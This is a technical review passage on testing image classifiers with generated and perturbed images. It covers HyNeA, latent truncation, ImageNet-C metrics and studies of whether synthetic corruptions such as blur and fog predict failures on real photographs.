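Weissl and colleagues tested HyNeA on ten ImageNet classes, including several sharks and rays, and on faces and street scenes. They report that it found 20% to 100% more relevant failures than two other generator-based tools in a comparable running time. People rated its images as up to 90% more realistic. One of the other tools, GIFTbench, also uses diffusion models, so the type of generator alone doesn't explain the gain. The comparisons include only generator-based tools, so they don't show whether HyNeA finds more real errors than rotation or blur would.

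HyNeA's ImageNet generator takes the class as an input. Its face generator takes no label but produces only faces, and its street generator follows a text description and an outline of the scene. None of them has to fit a thousand unlabelled classes into one latent space, so these experiments do not test Yuan and colleagues' argument, but they do show that it is no longer a reason to avoid generators for real photographs.

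Starting from noise has a drawback for testing because the first image has no label. HyNeA therefore keeps the image only if the classifier under test recognises the requested class. If the generator produces a good image of a goldfish that the classifier doesn't recognise, this check discards a real classifier error.

### Trading variety for recognisable images

Many generators have a setting that trades variety for realism. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* examines one called truncation, using GANs of the StyleGAN2 type that receive the class as an input. Truncation moves each point w towards the average point w̄:

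w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

The point stays where it is when ψ = 1, while at ψ = 0.6 a value 2 above the average moves to 1.2 above it. Lowering ψ makes the images more typical of their class and more like one another.

To find errors, the tool mixes the point for one class with the point for a rival class and searches for the smallest share of the rival that changes the classifier's prediction. The resulting images lie near the border between the two classes, where the correct label is most doubtful. Two people decided whether each image was a valid example of its intended class. The table shows the percentage of the 25 images per setting that they accepted, and the average LPIPS distance between the accepted images, where a higher distance means more variety.

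| ψ | MNIST, accepted | MNIST, variety | Fashion-MNIST, accepted | Fashion-MNIST, variety | CIFAR-10, accepted | CIFAR-10, variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 44% | 0.19 | 92% | 0.24 | 52% | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 48% | 0.22 | 96% | 0.24 | 52% | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 64% | 0.22 | 100% | 0.17 | 64% | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 56% | 0.19 | 100% | 0.20 | 60% | 0.41 |
| 0.6 | 80% | 0.15 | 96% | 0.17 | 68% | 0.38 |
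| 0.5 | 68% | 0.14 | 100% | 0.17 | 64% | 0.34 |

Lowering ψ generally made the images more likely to be accepted but less varied. On MNIST, the number accepted rose from 11 to 20 at ψ = 0.6, while variety fell by about a fifth. Each image accounts for 4 percentage points, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. On CIFAR-10, for example, only four more images were accepted at the best setting than without truncation.

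An adaptive version lowers ψ separately for each starting point and only as far as necessary. On MNIST, people accepted 15 of its 25 images, which had more variety than those from any fixed setting. It needed 161 starting points, compared with 455 at ψ = 0.6. There was no such benefit on CIFAR-10, where people accepted 13 images, the same number as without truncation.

A tester who alters photographs makes a similar trade-off when choosing the largest rotation angle or the strongest noise. But a rotation limit of 4 degrees can be based on how a camera is mounted, and a person can understand what it permits. A ψ of 0.6 has no such physical meaning, and the best value differs between datasets, so testers have to find it by looking at generated images.

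### Using generated images as seeds

Riccio and Tonella suggest combining the methods. A generator would first produce new images, a validator would remove the invalid ones, and a pixel-level tool would make small changes to the rest. The generator would supply poses and backgrounds missing from the original photographs, and the small changes would be less likely to alter the label than moving further through latent space.

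Rotations and blurs could be applied at the same stage. If a person labels 200 generated seed images and a tool makes 50 altered copies of each, those 200 human decisions produce 10,000 tests. The person's check is important because all 50 copies inherit any mistake in a seed's label. It is also best to choose the seeds before searching for errors, so that the search doesn't favour seeds with changed labels.

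This approach still needs a suitable generator. DeepWalk's generator took a day to train for 100 ImageNet classes and two hours for CIFAR-10, whereas rotating or blurring an image needs no training. In a domain with few photographs, the generator may also fail to learn the rare cases the tester wants to add.

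## Whether failures on perturbed images predict failures on real photographs

Testers alter photographs to find out where a classifier will fail in use, so how realistic the altered images look matters less than whether networks that fail on them also fail on real photographs. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) took networks that label every pixel of a street scene and tested them on images with artificial snow and on photographs of real snow. The artificial snow looked different from real snow, but the networks that did well on one mostly did well on the other. A slightly brightened street photograph can look natural, but scores on brightened photographs did not predict scores on photographs taken at night well.

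Realism and usefulness therefore need separate measurements. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) does this for artificial fog. It uses people's judgments of which of two versions looks more real, and measures object detectors' performance separately, because detection results cannot measure realism.

### ImageNet-C

Much of the evidence comes from ImageNet-C, a benchmark that Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 kinds of change, which they call corruptions, to ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs at five levels of severity, producing 3.75 million images. The table groups the corruptions by how they work.

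| Type of change | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Pixel-level | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise, brightness, contrast |
| Blur | defocus, motion, frosted glass, zoom |
| Weather drawn over the picture | snow, frost, fog |
| Other | elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Only defocus and motion blur are convolutions with a single kernel. Frosted-glass blur shuffles nearby pixels, and zoom blur averages copies of the picture enlarged by different amounts.

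ImageNet-C largely omits affine transformations. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out that it has no shifts, rotations or occlusions. Hendrycks and Dietterich put shifts, rotations, scaling and tilts into a companion set, ImageNet-P, which measures how often a prediction changes as a picture changes in small steps. A good score on ImageNet-C is therefore no evidence that a network can handle the rotations that caused large drops in accuracy in the tests by Engstrom and colleagues.

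The error measure compares each network with AlexNet, an early image classifier. If E(s) is a network's error rate at severity s, its corruption error for one corruption is

CE = 100 × [E(1) + … + E(5)] / [E(1) + … + E(5) for AlexNet]

If AlexNet's five error rates add up to 395% and another network's add up to 275%, the other network's CE is about 70. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average CE over the 15 corruptions. It is measured relative to AlexNet's errors, so it is not an error rate.

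ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7, so it makes roughly three-quarters as many errors as AlexNet on corrupted photographs. On unaltered photographs it makes 55% as many (23.9% against 43.5%), so corruption removes part of its advantage. A second measure, relative mCE, divides the increase in a network's error caused by corruption by the same increase for AlexNet. By that measure, robustness had slightly declined from AlexNet to ResNet.

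*Suppress and Diversify* (2026) also uses two later benchmarks, ImageNet-C̄, with 10 new corruptions, and ImageNet-3DCC, with 12 based on three-dimensional effects. New corruptions are useful because developers can fit their training to the old ones. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that some training methods did well on ImageNet-C only because the image changes they used resembled its corruptions.

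### Evidence against transfer

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) made the largest comparison with unaltered photographs in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They tested 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions. The artificial conditions included 38 corruptions, among them those of ImageNet-C. The natural ones included video frames, ObjectNet (a set of objects in unusual scenes) and ImageNetV2 (a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set).

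More accurate networks tend to do better on every test, which can make two unrelated tests appear to agree. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted a curve, β, to 78 ordinarily trained networks. It predicts a network's accuracy on the new photographs from its accuracy on the standard test set. They define effective robustness as the difference between actual and predicted accuracy:

ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

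Suppose ordinary networks with 76% accuracy on ImageNet usually reach 64% on ImageNetV2. A network that scores 76% on ImageNet and 66% on ImageNetV2 then has an effective robustness of 2 percentage points.

The curve fitted ImageNetV2 almost perfectly, so accuracy on the standard test set largely predicted accuracy on the new photographs. Taori and colleagues then tested whether the remaining networks, such as those with special training, that beat the prediction on corrupted images also beat it on ImageNetV2. The correlation between the two margins was only 0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the variation. For adversarial pixel changes, it was −0.05. The other natural test sets gave similar results.

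Some single corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted results on newly collected datasets of real photographs better than others. But training networks on those corruptions barely improved their results on the new datasets, even though it fixed their failures on the altered images.

Resistance to adversarial pixel changes did carry over to one natural test, which takes the worst result among neighbouring video frames. On one of the two video sets, adversarially trained networks were on average 6.7 points more accurate than their ordinary accuracy predicted. But adversarial training had lowered their ordinary accuracy so much that ResNet-50 networks still did 8.5 points worse than without it.

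ImageNetV2 is an attempt to reproduce ImageNet, not a collection of damaged pictures, so these results do not show that blur tests fail to predict errors on blurry photographs. How much harder ImageNetV2 is than the original test set is also disputed. Networks were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on it, but a later analysis estimated that the drop is only 3.6 points after correcting for a bias in how its pictures were selected.

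### Real blurry photographs

Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, compared artificial blur with real blur. They searched Flickr for ImageNet class names together with the word "blurry" and collected 1,000 photographs from 100 classes. The table shows error rates for eight of their ten networks. "Artificial blur" is the average over ImageNet-C's four types of blur.

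| Network | Unaltered | Artificial blur | Real blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 65% | 58.7% |
| with speckle noise in training | 24.2% | 62% | 56.9% |
| with ten times more labelled data | 22.4% | 59% | 54.8% |
| with AugMix | 22.5% | 54% | 54.4% |
| with DeepAugment | 23.3% | 55% | 54.2% |
| with AugMix and DeepAugment | 24.2% | 45% | 51.7% |
| with adversarial training | 46.2% | 74% | 71.6% |
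| ResNet-152, a larger network | 21.7% | 58% | 54.3% |

AugMix randomly combines simple image changes during training. DeepAugment alters a neural network, then passes training images through it to distort them.

Across all ten networks, the published error rates on artificial and real blur have a correlation of 0.87, which rises to 0.94 without the adversarially trained network. Ordinary accuracy explains little of this correlation, because the other nine networks all have error rates between 21.7% and 25.4% on unaltered photographs. The network trained with both AugMix and DeepAugment is slightly worse than plain ResNet-50 on those photographs but clearly better on real blur.

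The size of the improvement carries over less well. Combining the two training methods cut the error on artificial blur by 20 points but on real blur by only 7. AugMix's lead over extra labelled data also shrinks, from 5 points on artificial blur to 0.4 on the real photographs. With 1,000 photographs, each error rate has a margin of about 3 points either way, so the 0.4-point lead could easily be due to chance.

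Some of Hendrycks and colleagues' experiments support a narrower claim than their conclusion that ImageNet-C is a "controlled and systematic proxy for real-world robustness". They trained classifiers to recognise types of business from North American shopfronts and tested them on French ones. ResNet-50's error rate rose from 27.2% to 56.7%, and training with AugMix reduced it only to 55.4%. For photographs of clothes, they tried a training method that erases rectangles from the images, much like the patches testers use. This raised the score on heavily covered clothes only from 41.2 to 42.6.

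### Real weather

Agnihotri and colleagues trained their networks on Cityscapes, a set of clear-weather street photographs. They compared the networks' results on artificially corrupted Cityscapes images with their results on ACDC, a set of street photographs taken at night or in fog, rain or snow. They used only the middle severity of each corruption, because earlier work had found the lowest too weak and the highest too strong.

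| Artificial change | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 corruptions | all of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | night | 0.270 |

Artificial frost predicted the results in real fog much better than artificial fog did, although it is a picture of ice laid over the street scene. The weak result for fog fits the fact that the benchmark's fog does not vary with distance. The weak result for brightness is also unsurprising, since that corruption lightens pictures instead of darkening them as night does.

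The overall correlation of 0.759 doesn't justify Agnihotri and colleagues' inference that researchers don't need to photograph difficult conditions. It leaves about 42% of the variation unexplained, and a tester who relied on the artificial fog could easily choose the wrong network for real fog. Agnihotri and colleagues also compared raw scores, so part of the agreement may come from some networks being better in all conditions.

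Better simulation might make failures on perturbed images more predictive of failures on real photographs. Defogging networks trained on *SynFog*'s fog images produced natural colours on real foggy photographs, while the same designs trained on two older artificial datasets left colour errors and other flaws. This result concerns training data, so it is only indirect evidence about tests. *Rain Beyond Streaks* (2026) simulates ten intensities of rain on each clear street scene and compares the results with photographs of real rain from two datasets.

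### How both findings can hold

The positive results mostly come from comparing an artificial corruption with the same condition in real photographs, while Taori and colleagues compared average performance over many corruptions with performance on photographs that differ in other ways. Learning to cope with blur, for example, does not teach a network what shopfronts in France look like.

A real improvement on one kind of photograph may barely change the error rate on a general test set. Suppose 5% of the photographs in an app are blurry and a new network's error rate on them is 7 percentage points lower than the old one's. If nothing else changes, the overall error rate falls by only 0.35 points. A tester who looked only at the overall rate might conclude that the blur test had predicted nothing, even though the network that did better on it also did better on blurry photographs.

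### Does ImageNet-C still separate the best models?

Many current networks learn from huge collections of web images, including noisy, blurred and heavily compressed ones. Li and colleagues argue that ImageNet-C therefore no longer tests how a network handles unfamiliar damage. When they reduced the task to 16 broad classes, such as "dog" and "boat", the scores of strong networks levelled off near the maximum.

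One benchmark uses six deliberately strange distortions, including mosaics built from other pictures, stickers and bent vertical lines. The scores of nine networks trained on web images had a standard deviation of about 27 points on this benchmark, compared with about 10 on other common benchmarks of unfamiliar images. One large network classified 99.8% of the unaltered pictures correctly but only 24.6% of those covered in stickers. After training on the distortions, it got 67.4% of them right, which shows that many of the pictures it had misclassified still contained enough information to classify them.

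LAION-C is a good test of unfamiliar input, but Li and colleagues did not check whether failures on it predict failures on real photographs. ImageNet-C is useful for testing how a network handles familiar distortions such as blur, even if the network saw blurred pictures in training, provided it didn't see the test photographs themselves.

ImageNet-C with all 1,000 classes still separated strong networks in 2025. *DINOv3* (2025) compares nine image encoders by training a simple classifier on the output of each. The encoders' ImageNet-C scores, where lower is better, ranged from 19.6 to 40.0, while their accuracies on the ordinary ImageNet validation set ranged only from 84.8% to 89.3%.

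However, the encoders ranked differently on ImageNet-C than on natural photographs. DINOv2 ranked third on ImageNet-C but second-to-last on ObjectNet, while SigLIP 2 ranked sixth on ImageNet-C and third on ObjectNet. In the published figures for the nine encoders, the correlation between performance on ImageNet-C and on ObjectNet is 0.72, but it drops to 0.39 without the weakest encoder. Ordinary ImageNet accuracy predicts ObjectNet results better, with a correlation of 0.88 across all nine encoders and 0.73 without the weakest.

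Nine encoders are too few for a firm conclusion, but the pattern resembles what Taori and colleagues found in 2020. Nobody appears to have repeated their large comparison, or the one on real blurry photographs, with current models, so it is unknown whether the older correlations still hold.

### Vision-language models

*Response Wide Shut?* (2025) describes vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, as fairly robust to many common corruptions, presumably because their training data contain so many examples. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a benchmark with 14 corruptions in which robustness and accuracy were only weakly related, so a corruption test can still provide information that an ordinary accuracy score doesn't.

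*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 openly available models with 49 kinds of image change in 133 settings, including the affine transformations that ImageNet-C omits. On 869 multiple-choice questions that depend heavily on the picture, nine of the models answered 85% to 91% correctly with unaltered images.

The visible damage to a picture was a poor predictor of how much accuracy fell. Strong darkening lowered accuracy by an average of 1.6 points, while the mildest frosted-glass blur lowered it by 8.1. The largest losses, of up to 34 points, came from resampling and geometric distortion. Turning the picture upside down lowered accuracy more than 39 of the 42 graded changes did at full strength. Some of that loss may come from the test itself, because the expected answers stayed the same even though flipping a picture changes the correct answer to a question such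 as which object is at the top.

Saxena and colleagues used only artificial changes, so their results show which changes the models are sensitive to but not how often they would fail on real photographs. Phone pictures can easily be sideways or badly resized, so failures on those changes are plausible in use, while a mild frosted-glass effect is less common.

### What a fair comparison needs

To find out whether an artificial change predicts real failures, a tester needs three images of the same scene: a clear photograph, a photograph taken in the real condition, and a copy of the clear photograph altered to match the severity of that condition. If the scenes differ, as they do in the comparison of Cityscapes with ACDC, differences in streets and cameras may cause some of the errors.

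Blur is the easiest perturbation to compare with real photographs. A tester can put a camera on a tripod, photograph an object in focus, then turn the focus ring by a measured amount and photograph it again. Applying a blur filter of matching width to the first photograph produces the artificial test image.

Suppose a tester compares artificial with real blur on 1,000 scenes that two networks both classify correctly in sharp photographs. Each network fails on 200 of the artificially blurred pictures and 150 of the photographs with real blur.

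| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Fails on both versions | 120 | 30 |
| Fails on the artificial version only | 80 | 170 |
| Fails on the real version only | 30 | 120 |
| Fails on neither | 770 | 680 |

Network A's failures on perturbed images strongly predict its failures on real photographs. It fails on the real photograph in 60% of the scenes where it fails on the perturbed image, compared with 4% of the other scenes. For network B, both figures are 15%, so its failures on perturbed images do not help predict which real photographs it will fail on. The two networks have identical error rates, so the difference is visible only when each scene's perturbed image is paired with its real photograph. The studies of real blur and real weather compared networks' overall scores, so they could not detect this difference.

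Fog is much harder to match. *FogDrive* (2026) notes that testers cannot choose the density of real fog, and that real fog usually comes with different light and traffic and without a clear picture of the same scene. It therefore uses a driving simulator to produce each scene in clear air and with visibility of about 165, 100 and 50 metres. This controls the scene and the severity, but the fog is still artificial. To get matching real photographs, a tester could leave a camera and a visibility meter at the roadside and use only the objects that stay in place, such as signs and parked cars.

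Severity needs a physical unit if failures on perturbed images are to predict failures on real photographs. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) contrasts benchmark fog, which is designed to stress a model, with physical fog models, in which strength depends on distance, density or visibility. A benchmark level such as "severity 3" does not correspond to a measured visibility. The highest level can also remove the evidence for the label. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out severity 5 of ImageNet-C because the object is often no longer visible.

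The spacing of severity levels also affects how networks compare. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024) finds that ImageNet-C's five levels cover the range of visible change unevenly. With Gaussian noise, two networks with almost the same ImageNet-C accuracy differed once the test images covered the range continuously, and another pair swapped ranks. A ranking made at a single severity may therefore not hold at the severity that occurs in use.
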